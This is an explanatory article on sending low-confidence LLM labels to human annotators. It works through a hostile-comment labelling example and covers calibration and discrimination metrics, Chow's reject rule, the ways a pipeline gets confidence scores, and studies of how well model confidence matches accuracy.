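# Escalating uncertain cases from LLM labellers to human annotators

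## What is confidence-based escalation?

Confidence-based escalation divides labelling work between a large language model (LLM) and human annotators. The model labels every item and gives each label a score, which is meant to be the probability that the label is right. Human annotators then review only the items whose score falls below a chosen value. This is appealing because human labels are slow and expensive, while model labels are cheap but wrong often enough to matter. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, calls this the dominant strategy for combining LLMs with human annotators. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for LLM annotation in software engineering research, lists it among six common arrangements, including ones where the model does all the labelling or only filters out irrelevant items before people start. It also warns that relying too much on model confidence can spread unchecked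 errors.

### One item's path through the pipeline

Suppose a research team wants to sort comments under news articles into "hostile" and "not hostile". It starts with a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for hard cases, such as whether sarcasm or insults aimed at an institution count as hostile. The team puts the codebook and a comment into a prompt and asks the LLM labeller to choose one of the two labels. For the comment "Another triumph for our brilliant council", the model returns "hostile". The pipeline also obtains a confidence score for that label, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.62, below the team's threshold of 0.80, the comment goes to a human annotator, whose label replaces the model's. If the score is 0.93, the pipeline keeps "hostile" without human review.

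Working systems add other components to confidence-based escalation. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline TikTok uses to label about 200,000 videos a day. TikTok's guidelines can run to tens of thousands of words, too long for a model to apply reliably all at once, so one version of the labeller applies them in pieces (17 for sexually suggestive content) and labels a video as a violation if it violates any piece. The pipeline accepts "violation" when the model's probability that a video breaks the rules is above an upper threshold and "no violation" when it is below a lower one, and people label everything in between.

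Cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 on the probability of "violation" are equivalent to a single confidence threshold of 0.80, because a probability of 0.03 for "violation" is a confidence of 0.97 in "no violation". An uneven pair of cut-offs lets the platform require more certainty for one label than for the other. If the human annotator and the model disagree, a second person looks at the video and the majority decides. Staff also spot-check the model's kept labels at the same rate as human labels, which matters because hardly anyone would otherwise look at them.

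### The running example

Suppose the team labels 1,000 comments, and each comment also has a reference label, which is the label treated as correct when the team measures accuracy. It is usually a human majority or an adjudicated decision. A real team has reference labels only for a sample, because it would not need the pipeline if it had them for every comment. The model labels 850 comments correctly and 150 wrongly, and 200 comments have scores below the threshold.

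| | Model label right | Model label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 720 | 80 (missed errors) | 800 |
| Escalated | 130 (needless escalations) | 70 (caught errors) | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

A needless escalation takes up a reviewer's time on a label that was already right. A missed error is a wrong label that stays in the data because its score cleared the threshold. Coverage, the share of items whose model label the pipeline keeps, is 800/1,000 = 0.80. Accuracy among the kept labels is 720/800 = 0.90, compared with 0.85 for all the model's labels.

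In the table, escalation catches 70 of the 150 errors (47%), and only 35% of the 200 reviewed comments have a wrong label. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the finished data set has 920 correct labels. Had the team sent 200 random comments to review instead, it could have expected to find 30 errors and finish with 880 correct labels. Selecting comments by confidence score therefore corrects 40 more labels than random selection would be expected to, but it still misses 80 errors.

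The numbers are invented, but a high share of needless escalations is plausible. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of clinical trial documents, human experts reviewed the 40 data elements with the lowest LLM confidence and confirmed the model's output on 35 of them. They also confirmed all 24 elements drawn at random from the rest. That is encouraging, but finding no errors in a sample of 24 is still compatible with an error rate of around one in ten.

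*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), includes a measure of overall quality that adds the correct labels kept to the wrong labels escalated, as a share of all items. The example pipeline keeps 720 correct labels and escalates 70 wrong ones out of 1,000 items, so it scores 0.79. Without any escalation, it would score 0.85. Escalation lowers the score because the measure treats an unnecessary review as being as bad as a wrong label in the finished data, though few teams would weigh the two equally.

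### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two quite separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of labels that are right at that confidence. If c is the score, perfect calibration means

Pr(label right | c = p) = p, for every value p that the score takes.

If the scores are calibrated, four in five comments with a score of 0.80 should have a correct label. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right labels above wrong ones, regardless of their absolute values. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the difference as knowing the average error rate versus knowing which answers are wrong.

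The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fourfold table allows a rough estimate. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong label from the thousand, the pipeline kept the right label and escalated the wrong one in 40%, and did the reverse in 8%. In the remaining 52%, both labels fall on the same side of the threshold, so the table doesn't show which scored higher. Counting half of these pairs as correctly ranked gives an AUROC of about 0.66.

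For calibration, the standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N items into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its number of items n_b:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score skips the bins. With y = 1 for a right label and y = 0 for a wrong one, it is the mean squared distance between score and outcome:

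Brier = (1/N) × sum over items of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) notes that the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Murphy's standard decomposition separates them: Brier = reliability − resolution + a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared calibration gap. Resolution measures how far accuracy at different score levels differs from overall accuracy, so a score that sorts items well has high resolution.

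If every comment in the running example gets the same score, 0.85, all items fall into one bin where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.85, so the ECE is exactly zero. But the score can't help choose which comments to escalate, because any threshold escalates either all 1,000 or none. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) both make this point in general form. The table below compares the constant score with two others. To keep the arithmetic short, each of these takes just two values, one for the 800 kept comments and one for the 200 escalated.

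| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Wrong labels among 200 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 for every comment | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.50 | 30 (random draw) |
| 0.90 if kept, 0.65 if escalated | 0 | 0.1175 | 0.66 | 70 |
| 0.95 if kept, 0.75 if escalated | 0.06 | 0.1215 | 0.66 | 70 |

The overconfident score in the bottom row has the worst ECE of the three and picks exactly the same comments as the well-calibrated one above it. The Brier score does put the constant score last, but the differences are small, because most of each value simply reflects the model's 15% error rate. (For a constant score q, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the formula q² + a(1 − 2q), which yields the 0.1275.)

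In practice, a confidence score can come close to the constant score. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several scores on the same 842 questions, of which the models got only 28% right. Verbalized confidence, which a model states in its answer when asked, had an ECE of 0.033 after recalibration, against 0.068 for a consensus-based score. Its ECE was lower because it stayed near the average, and its resolution was half as high, 0.032 against 0.064. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A probe of the model's internal states had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10 on the same data.

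Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, report a similar case among models that return a probability for each permitted label instead of free text. A small open model had a lower median ECE than its commercial counterpart (0.128 against 0.157), but they judged that its scores had "almost no ranking value". They base this largely on the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, which differs from the AUROC. That area also shrinks when a model is inaccurate, as this one was, so the evidence that its scores rank poorly is weaker than their wording implies.

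### Where the threshold rule comes from

The idea is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an input. Let a wrong label cost 1 and a rejection cost c. Keeping a label that is right with probability p costs 1 − p on average, so rejection is the cheaper choice once 1 − p reaches c:

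reject if p ≤ 1 − c

Setting c = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.80 and implies that the team in the running example considers one wrong label as bad as five reviews. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold p lies. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a probability of 0.88 therefore leads to the same decision as 0.96.

But p has to be the true probability, so the model's stated confidence must be calibrated. If labels with a stated confidence of 0.85 are right only 75% of the time, the pipeline keeps comments that Chow's rule would send to review. A team can correct a uniform bias like this by moving the threshold, if it has enough reference labels to notice the bias. Uneven errors are harder to correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, Chow's rule no longer gives the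 best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Later work on selective classification dropped the explicit costs and studied the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, or how many items a model can keep while its error rate stays under a given limit. Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same cost, c, regardless of who handles the item or how often that person is wrong. Learning to defer, a line of research from the late 2010s, also trains the system on the expert's decisions, so that it can hand over the items on which the expert is likely to do better. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that most of the literature still treats the cost of rejection as constant.

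LLM labelling took the plain threshold from older classification systems. Yi traces the practice to a 2021 experiment in which people relabelled GPT-3's lowest-confidence outputs, and to pipelines that followed as LLM annotation spread from 2023, including MEGAnno+ in 2024. CoAnnotating, from 2023, also divides items between people and a model by the model's uncertainty. The older systems rejected inputs for classifiers trained on labelled examples of the same task, and those examples could also be used to set the threshold. An LLM labeller needs only a codebook and a prompt, so a team can start without any labelled examples, but then it has nothing to check the confidence scores against.

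### What a pipeline is for

Whether the result in the fourfold table is good depends on the team's aim. If the aim is to catch model errors, the 80 errors that got through matter most. A team building a test set on which others will measure their own systems would probably find that too many and raise the threshold. But a higher threshold can also send many more correct labels to humans. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives an illustration in which a well-calibrated score reduces the error rate from 25% to 5% only by giving up more than half of the valid answers. In a labelling pipeline, all of those valid answers would be escalated needlessly.

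A team that wants to save money needs to know how much human work it can remove before quality drops below an acceptable level. Chen and colleagues define the saving as the largest share of videos the model can label while overall quality stays no worse than with human labels alone. By that definition, human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions. The human baseline was not especially high, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.730 for sexually suggestive content. Missed errors are acceptable here as long as people would have made about as many. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a wrong label.

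Finding ambiguous items is a separate task. An item is ambiguous if careful annotators using the same codebook give it different labels, and the fourfold table has no column for such items. If three of five annotators call the sarcastic comment about the council hostile, the reference label is "hostile", the model was right, and the escalation counts as needless. Yet a team revising its codebook would want to see that comment, because the codebook doesn't settle how to label it. A low score also doesn't always mean that an item is ambiguous. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish rejecting inputs in regions where a model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, for instance because the classes overlap, from rejecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. A comment in an unfamiliar dialect may get a low score for the second reason and still be clear to everyone who speaks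 the dialect.

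## Where does a confidence score come from?

In the running example, the label "hostile" for the comment "Another triumph for our brilliant council" has a confidence score of 0.62. A pipeline can get that number in several ways, which differ in the access to the model they need and the errors they miss. Some of these methods rank comments identically when there are only two labels, so suppose the team splits "not hostile" into "critical" and "neutral".

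Another comment, "This council is a pack of thieves", helps show what each method misses. The codebook counts insults aimed at an institution as "critical", but the model fails to apply that rule and returns "hostile".

| Source of the score | What the team needs | Calls per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model's text output | 1, or 2 if the team asks after the label |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the interface, or the model's weights | 1 |
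| Agreement over repeated answers | Text output | One per repeat, often 5 to 10 |
| Disagreement between models | Text output from every model | One per model |
| Trained estimator | Text output, and graded answers to train on | 1, plus one run of the estimator |

### Verbalized confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The prompt includes a line requesting a number from 0 to 100, and the model answers, for example, "hostile, 62". The number comes in the same call as the label, so it adds only a few tokens. Ibrahim and Zaki used this method with 19 LLMs. To check whether the extra line affected the labels, they ran 48 comparisons with and without it. The median change in accuracy was +0.2 percentage points, but in one case accuracy changed by 11.4 points.

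The pipeline then has to extract the score from the text, which sometimes contains no usable number. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative confidence on 55% of items, apparently in place of an estimate. A pipeline that treated these as low scores would escalate more than half of the items, whether or not they were difficult.

The score also comes from the same model that chose the label. If the model failed to apply the rule about institutions, asking for a number doesn't make it check the label against the codebook, and it could easily return "hostile, 95" for the comment about thieves.

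### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the prompt asks for a single letter: A for "hostile", B for "critical" or C for "neutral". For the comment about the brilliant council, the model gives A a probability of 0.558, B 0.270 and C 0.072. The remaining 0.100 goes to tokens that aren't valid answers. Dividing the three probabilities by their sum, 0.900, gives 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08.

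*OrLog* (2026), a system for answering complex search queries, uses the same procedure with the tokens "True" and "False". It needs a single pass through the network and no repeated sampling.

There are three common ways to turn the label probabilities into one score. Maximum probability is the probability of the top label. The margin is the gap between the top two. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the labels:

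H = −sum over labels of p × ln(p)

Lower entropy means more certainty. With two labels, all three depend only on the top probability, so they rank comments in the same order. With three labels they can disagree:

| Comment | Hostile / critical / neutral | Maximum | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 / 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.58 / 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
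| 3 | 0.60 / 0.39 / 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Comment 1 is the most certain by maximum probability, comment 2 by margin and comment 3 by entropy. Only maximum probability is meant to estimate the chance that the label is right, so it is the measure that fits Chow's rule directly. The margin is better at finding close calls between two labels, which may help a team revise its codebook.

Token probabilities show how likely the model is to output a label, and a model that has misread the codebook can be very likely to output the wrong one. The probabilities are also less informative if the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the reasoning ends with "so this comment is hostile", the label "hostile" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was bad.

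Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, tested token probabilities on hard benchmark questions with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose probabilities are all visible. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.413, worse than chance. But those answers were often long, and most of their tokens had little to do with whether the answer was right, so the result is weaker evidence about one-token labels.

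### Which interfaces still return token probabilities?

Many commercial interfaces return only the finished text, a setting that *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as increasingly common. This rules out most methods that work from a single answer, because they need token probabilities, logits or the model's internal states. Ibrahim and Zaki got no usable token probabilities from any of their 19 LLMs.

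They reached all 19 LLMs through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, which may explain part of the result. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, got reliable probabilities through OpenRouter for two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but not for the other models there. It also got them for some open models through Fireworks and Together, two similar services. Several of the 19 LLMs, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, have public weights, so a team with suitable hardware can run them itself and read every probability. With closed models, the team depends on the provider, and Hayes and colleagues observe that providers increasingly hide this information for recent models.

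A newer option is to use the models mentioned earlier that return label probabilities directly, which are called decision models. The first commercial one, TypeSafe's Jev, came out in September 2026. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, it returned a full set of probabilities on every call, but its labels scored worse than the best LLM's on 14 of 15 tasks.

### Agreement over repeated answers

A team that sees only the model's text output can run the same prompt several times with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) above zero. If ten runs on the council comment give "hostile" seven times, "critical" twice and "neutral" once, the score for "hostile" is 0.70. The team can also reword the prompt between runs to see whether the label depends on the wording.

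The two methods can be combined where token probabilities are available. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes each option's probability under several wordings and uses either the average or the lowest value. If "hostile" gets 0.62, 0.71 and 0.41 under three wordings, the average is 0.58 and the lowest is 0.41. Using the lowest value is more cautious because a low probability under one wording is enough to make the whole score low.

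Repetition can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten runs wrongly label the comment about thieves "hostile", the score is still 1.0. Rewording the prompt might help if one version gets the model to apply the rule about institutions, but not if every version produces the same error.

Hayes and colleagues found this pattern on 700 hard questions. They took ten answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well agreement between them predicted a correct answer. The AUROC was 0.477, about the same as guessing. Semantic entropy, a related method that groups answers by meaning, scored 0.476 with ten answers and 0.477 with forty. Its AUROC fell to 0.352 on one set of reasoning problems, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong reasoning.

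Labelling is probably an easier test. Hayes and colleagues also attribute the failure to the software for comparing meanings, which works badly on answers several paragraphs long. A pipeline with three fixed labels can count the labels instead of comparing meanings. On easier questions with short answers, the same code reached AUROCs between 0.629 and 0.740.

### An early test with ChatGPT

*CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first papers to compare these signals for dividing labelling work between people and an LLM. It tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the standard version of ChatGPT, on six public datasets covering news topics, question types, paraphrases, changes in word meaning, stances on abortion and conversations that turn hostile. About 1,000 items were sampled from the larger datasets.

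ChatGPT labelled each item under seven types of prompt, including a plain instruction, a true/false question, a multiple-choice question and a leading question ("I think X, do you agree?"). The majority label became ChatGPT's label for the item. If five prompts give "hostile" and two give "critical", the entropy of the seven labels is 0.60. If all seven agree, it is zero.

Li and colleagues then compared ways of choosing which items ChatGPT should label. One chose items at random, another used the model's self-reported confidence averaged over the prompts, and the others used entropy, either over the seven prompt types or over repeats of one prompt. They fixed the share of items for ChatGPT in advance instead of setting a threshold, gave it the items with the lowest uncertainty, and used the existing human labels for the rest.

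They judged each mixture of labels by training the same small classifier, RoBERTa, on it and measuring the classifier's macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) on separate test data. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, for mixtures in which ChatGPT labelled 60% of the items.

| Dataset | Human labels only | Random | Self-reported confidence | Entropy, seven prompts | Entropy, one prompt |
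|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 88.2 | 79.8 | 84.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| TREC (question types) | 92.1 | 81.6 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 83.4 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| TempoWiC (word meaning) | 57.5 | 46.2 | 51.8 | 55.9 | 52.9 |
| Stance on abortion | 60.2 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 56.8 | 54.0 |
| Conversations | 71.3 | 57.1 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 54.1 |

Entropy over seven prompts beat random choice on five of the six datasets and beat self-reported confidence on four. Self-reported confidence did poorly partly because it hardly varied, with 94.3% of the scores on AG News between 0.8 and 1. On MRPC, the more confident labels matched the human labels less often. Repeating a single prompt was also weak, because ChatGPT usually gave the same answer each time, so most items had an entropy of zero.

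The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 21% over random choice, matches the TempoWiC row (55.9 against 46.2). The 46.2 seems to be an unusually bad draw, because with random choice the classifier scored higher, 50.3, when ChatGPT labelled 80% of the items and there were fewer human labels. At 80%, the improvement was only 7%.

The scores also measure how useful the labels were for training a classifier, not how many were right. A classifier can tolerate scattered errors in its training labels, but a team that publishes counts of hostile comments can't assume the errors cancel out. Even by this measure, the savings depended on the task. ChatGPT could label about a third of AG News without a loss of quality, but any use of it lowered the scores on the stance and conversation tasks.

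The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used gpt-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. Self-reported confidence is more dependable in some newer models. Ibrahim and Zaki found that for three Claude models, self-reported confidence was better calibrated than Jev's probabilities. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared methods that need only text output. They found that methods combining several signals did well under most conditions, and that methods in which the model compares candidate answers were also generally effective.

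### Disagreement between models

The team can also ask several models once each, instead of asking one model ten times, and escalate the comments on which they disagree. This can catch an error that one model makes every time, if another model doesn't make it too. If a second model applies the rule about institutions and labels the comment about thieves "critical", the comment goes to review, but if both models take "hostile" in its everyday sense, they agree on the wrong label. Disagreement can also mean that a comment is ambiguous and neither model has made a clear mistake.

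The value of escalating disagreements depends a lot on how good the second model is. In Ibrahim and Zaki's task on features of Indian English, Jev labelled 189 of 266 items correctly. The best LLM was right on 40 of the 77 that Jev got wrong, so escalating every disagreement would have caught at least those 40 errors. But the LLM was also wrong on 106 of the items that Jev got right, and escalating those would have been needless.

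### A separately trained estimator

The last method is to train another model to predict whether a label is right. Hayes and colleagues built their estimator, Pinocchio, for models that return no probabilities. They collected 32,419 answers from seven LLMs to questions from 20 benchmarks, graded each as right or wrong, and trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on the results.

The estimator takes as input the question, the answer and, if known, the names of the benchmark and the answering model. It then predicts one of two tokens, meaning "incorrect" or "correct", and the probability of "correct" is the score. This is in effect the token-probability method, applied to a model that the team runs itself.

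They tested it on 1,953 answers to questions that it hadn't seen in training:

| Score | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Verbalized confidence, recalibrated | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Another LLM (GPT-5-mini) as judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Recalibration here means using graded answers to map each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. It gave verbalized confidence the lowest ECE in the table but hardly improved how well the scores ranked answers, so on these questions Pinocchio would still be much better for choosing which items to escalate.

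The estimator also worked on 13 models whose answers were not in its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.814. Its probabilities transferred less well than its ranking. On four open models, the ECE was 0.259 before recalibrating with 100 graded answers per model and 0.058 after. A team would therefore need some reference labels before treating the score as a probability.

On Hayes and colleagues' test questions, a system could release 27% to 35% of answers without review, depending on the model, and keep 90% accuracy among them. They also estimate savings, using assumed prices. In a telehealth example, where a physician's review costs $25, a nurse's $10 and an automatic answer $0.50, the cost of 1,006 queries falls from $25,150 to $11,654, with 26 wrong answers sent out automatically. In a similar example for financial advice, the cost of 1,930 queries falls from $96,500 to $60,244.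 Both examples use benchmark questions, and neither measures how well the human reviewers would perform.

The tests did not include labelling with a codebook, and there are reasons to expect weaker results there. The AUROC fell to 0.813 without the names of the benchmark and the model. Cutting answers to 200 characters lowered it to 0.790, and a one-word label such as "hostile" gives the estimator much less text to work with. The AUROC was 0.653 on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test whose format is closer to labelling, though that result comes from only 90 answers.

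The tested version also reads only the first 1,500 characters of the question, which is too few for many codebooks. If the rule about institutions falls after that point, "hostile" will look like a sensible label for the comment about thieves. Training on the team's own labelled comments could teach the estimator that rule, but only if enough of them involve insults to institutions.

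## How well do LLM confidence scores match accuracy?

On a typical labelling task, the best current models state confidence within about seven percentage points of their accuracy, while the worst are off by more than thirty. These figures come from Ibrahim and Zaki, who tested 19 LLMs and several decision models on the same items. Their results vary so much between tasks that a model's average does little to predict how it will do with a new codebook.

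### Calibration on labelling tasks

Ibrahim and Zaki took 18 classification tasks from a 2024 evaluation of language models in social science. Ten involve labelling a sentence or short post (for example, deciding whether a headline is misinformation), six involve conversations or requests, and two involve longer documents. The 7,977 items come from public test sets, with at most 500 per task, and each has a single reference label. They used three tasks as a pilot and based their main results on the other 15.

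Expected calibration error (ECE) was computed for each model and task from the verbalized confidence or, for decision models, the returned confidence score, using 15 equal-width bins. The table shows the median ECE over the 15 tasks and the ECE on three of them: spotting misinformation, predicting whether a conversation will turn toxic, and identifying features of Indian English.

| Model | Median ECE, 15 tasks | Misinformation | Toxicity | Indian English |
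|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.272 |
| Jev (decision model) | 0.157 | 0.108 | 0.302 | 0.063 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 0.031 | 0.092 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.113 | 0.158 | 0.435 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.086 | 0.268 | 0.377 |

Before running the study, they predicted that Jev would have a lower median ECE than every LLM. It beat 16 of the 19, but Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.075) had lower medians. They also expected Jev to be poorly calibrated on Indian English, because its training probably included little dialect text, but it had the lowest ECE on that task of all the models in the main comparison. A team that chose a model for Indian English by median ECE would pick Opus 5 and get an ECE on that task more than four times as high as Jev's.

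Much of the variation among the LLMs seems to come from confidence that barely responds to difficulty. Luna's accuracy fell from 82% on the headlines to 43% on the Indian English items. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell only from about 0.91 to 0.81. An extreme case is the task on empathy in peer-support conversations, where every LLM had an ECE of at least 0.48.

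### What could change these figures

The choice of bins affects the calibration ranking. LLM confidence scores tend to fall on a few round values, mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, while Jev's scores spread over the whole range. When Ibrahim and Zaki switched to bins that each hold the same number of items, the median ECE of Sonnet 5 rose from 0.075 to 0.156, slightly worse than Jev's 0.154. Fable 5.1 went from 0.073 to 0.123 and Opus 5 from 0.066 to 0.089.

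Part of the reason is probably that ECE counts chance variation as miscalibration. If 500 items are split evenly into 15 bins, each bin holds about 33. If the true accuracy in a bin is 65%, the observed accuracy of 33 items will differ from it by about 0.07 on average, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. When bins have equal width instead, scores with only a few distinct values fall into fewer, larger bins, so chance adds less to their ECE. By this estimate, Opus 5's ECE of 0.089 is not far above what perfectly calibrated scores would get. Luna's ECE hardly changed (0.333 to 0.331) and is much too large to be due to chance.

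Each median also comes from only 15 tasks. Resampling the tasks gave a 95% interval of 0.046 to 0.137 for Opus 5 and 0.108 to 0.233 for Jev. These intervals overlap, so they are at most suggestive evidence that Opus 5 is better calibrated on labelling tasks in general.

A team's own data may also have a very different mix of labels from the test data. The toxicity test has 250 conversations that turned toxic and 250 that didn't. Suppose a model correctly labels nine in ten hostile comments and nine in ten of the others. In a balanced set, 90% of its "hostile" labels are right. If only 50 of 1,000 comments are hostile, it labels 45 of them and 95 of the other 950 as hostile, so only 32% of its "hostile" labels are right. A stated confidence of 0.90 in those labels would then be far too high, though it would be accurate for the balanced set.

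All 18 test sets were public before the models came out, so the models may have seen some of the reference labels in training. That could make them more accurate on the tests than on new comments. If their stated confidence didn't fall along with their accuracy, their calibration on new comments would be worse than in the table.

The study also reports Brier scores, with medians of 0.201 for Opus 5 and 0.539 for Jev, but these aren't comparable. The Brier score defined earlier can't exceed 1, and Jev's is 1.160 on the empathy task, so Jev's score must add up the squared errors for every label. An LLM that states one confidence number has only one squared error per item. Suppose a model gives "hostile" 0.62, "critical" 0.30 and "neutral" 0.08, and the reference label is "critical". The one-number version gives 0.62² = 0.38, and the summed version gives 0.62² + 0.70² + 0.08² = 0.88 for the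 same prediction.

Some decision models also report a "confidence" that is not the probability of the chosen label. Von, a small open model, reports the difference between its two highest label probabilities. Treated as a probability, that difference had a median ECE of 0.301, one of the worst in the study. The probability of Von's top label had a median ECE of 0.081, one of the best among the decision models. A team that set a threshold on the reported field without checking its definition would greatly underestimate the probability Von assigned to its top label.

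### Tests on question answering

Much of the other evidence comes from questions with one correct answer and no codebook. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident mainly on difficult material, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier science questions and reading comprehension, most models were underconfident.

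One of the six sets resembles checking somebody else's labels. The models saw a question with a proposed answer, which was false about half the time, and stated how confident they were that the answer was correct. They were overconfident on this set too.

The six sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for each estimate. The models were overconfident at the 1-year margin, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%, and underconfident at the 20-year margin, where the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

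Psychologists have long observed that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. It doesn't require a general tendency to overrate oneself. The effect will appear if confidence is a noisy signal that reacts only partly to difficulty. Luna's results on headlines and dialect fit this pattern, although its confidence was probably too high on both tasks.

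Models that reason at length before answering were less prone to growing overconfident as questions got harder. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues measured this tendency on a scale where 0 means confidence falls in step with the achievable accuracy and 1 means it doesn't fall at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model in the test, scored 0.996, so its confidence was practically the same whatever the margin. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the rest.

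The test included only questions that every model answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. If harder problems were more likely to produce unusable answers, the results would understate overconfidence. The models tested are also older, and predicting lifespans is very different from applying a codebook.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 new multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. The test is private, which avoids the risk that models have already seen the answers. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of specific words from books, and facts a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A human volunteer with internet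 access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%. This doesn't necessarily show poor calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues present it as a sign of that. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated on average, yet its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Guessing at 25% gets a better score only because its outcome is easier to predict. Flash-Lite's score does show miscalibration, because it is above 0.25, the maximum for a perfectly calibrated model. Most of its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%.

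On the unknowable questions, the better models were underconfident. They usually stated about 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. This error is fairly harmless for most purposes, but in a labelling pipeline it would add needless escalations.

GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. In the labelling study, Ibrahim and Zaki ran all the GPT-5.6 and Gemini models at low effort, so some of the gap between those models and Claude may come from that setting. A team willing to pay for more reasoning might get better confidence scores from Sol or Luna than the table shows.

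### Why are models overconfident?

The usual explanation for poor calibration is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in text. Developers then use instruction tuning to make it follow requests, typically by training it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Research from 2023 linked this stage to worse calibration. That year, Tian and colleagues found that verbalized confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, while Xiong and colleagues found that it was still usually too high.

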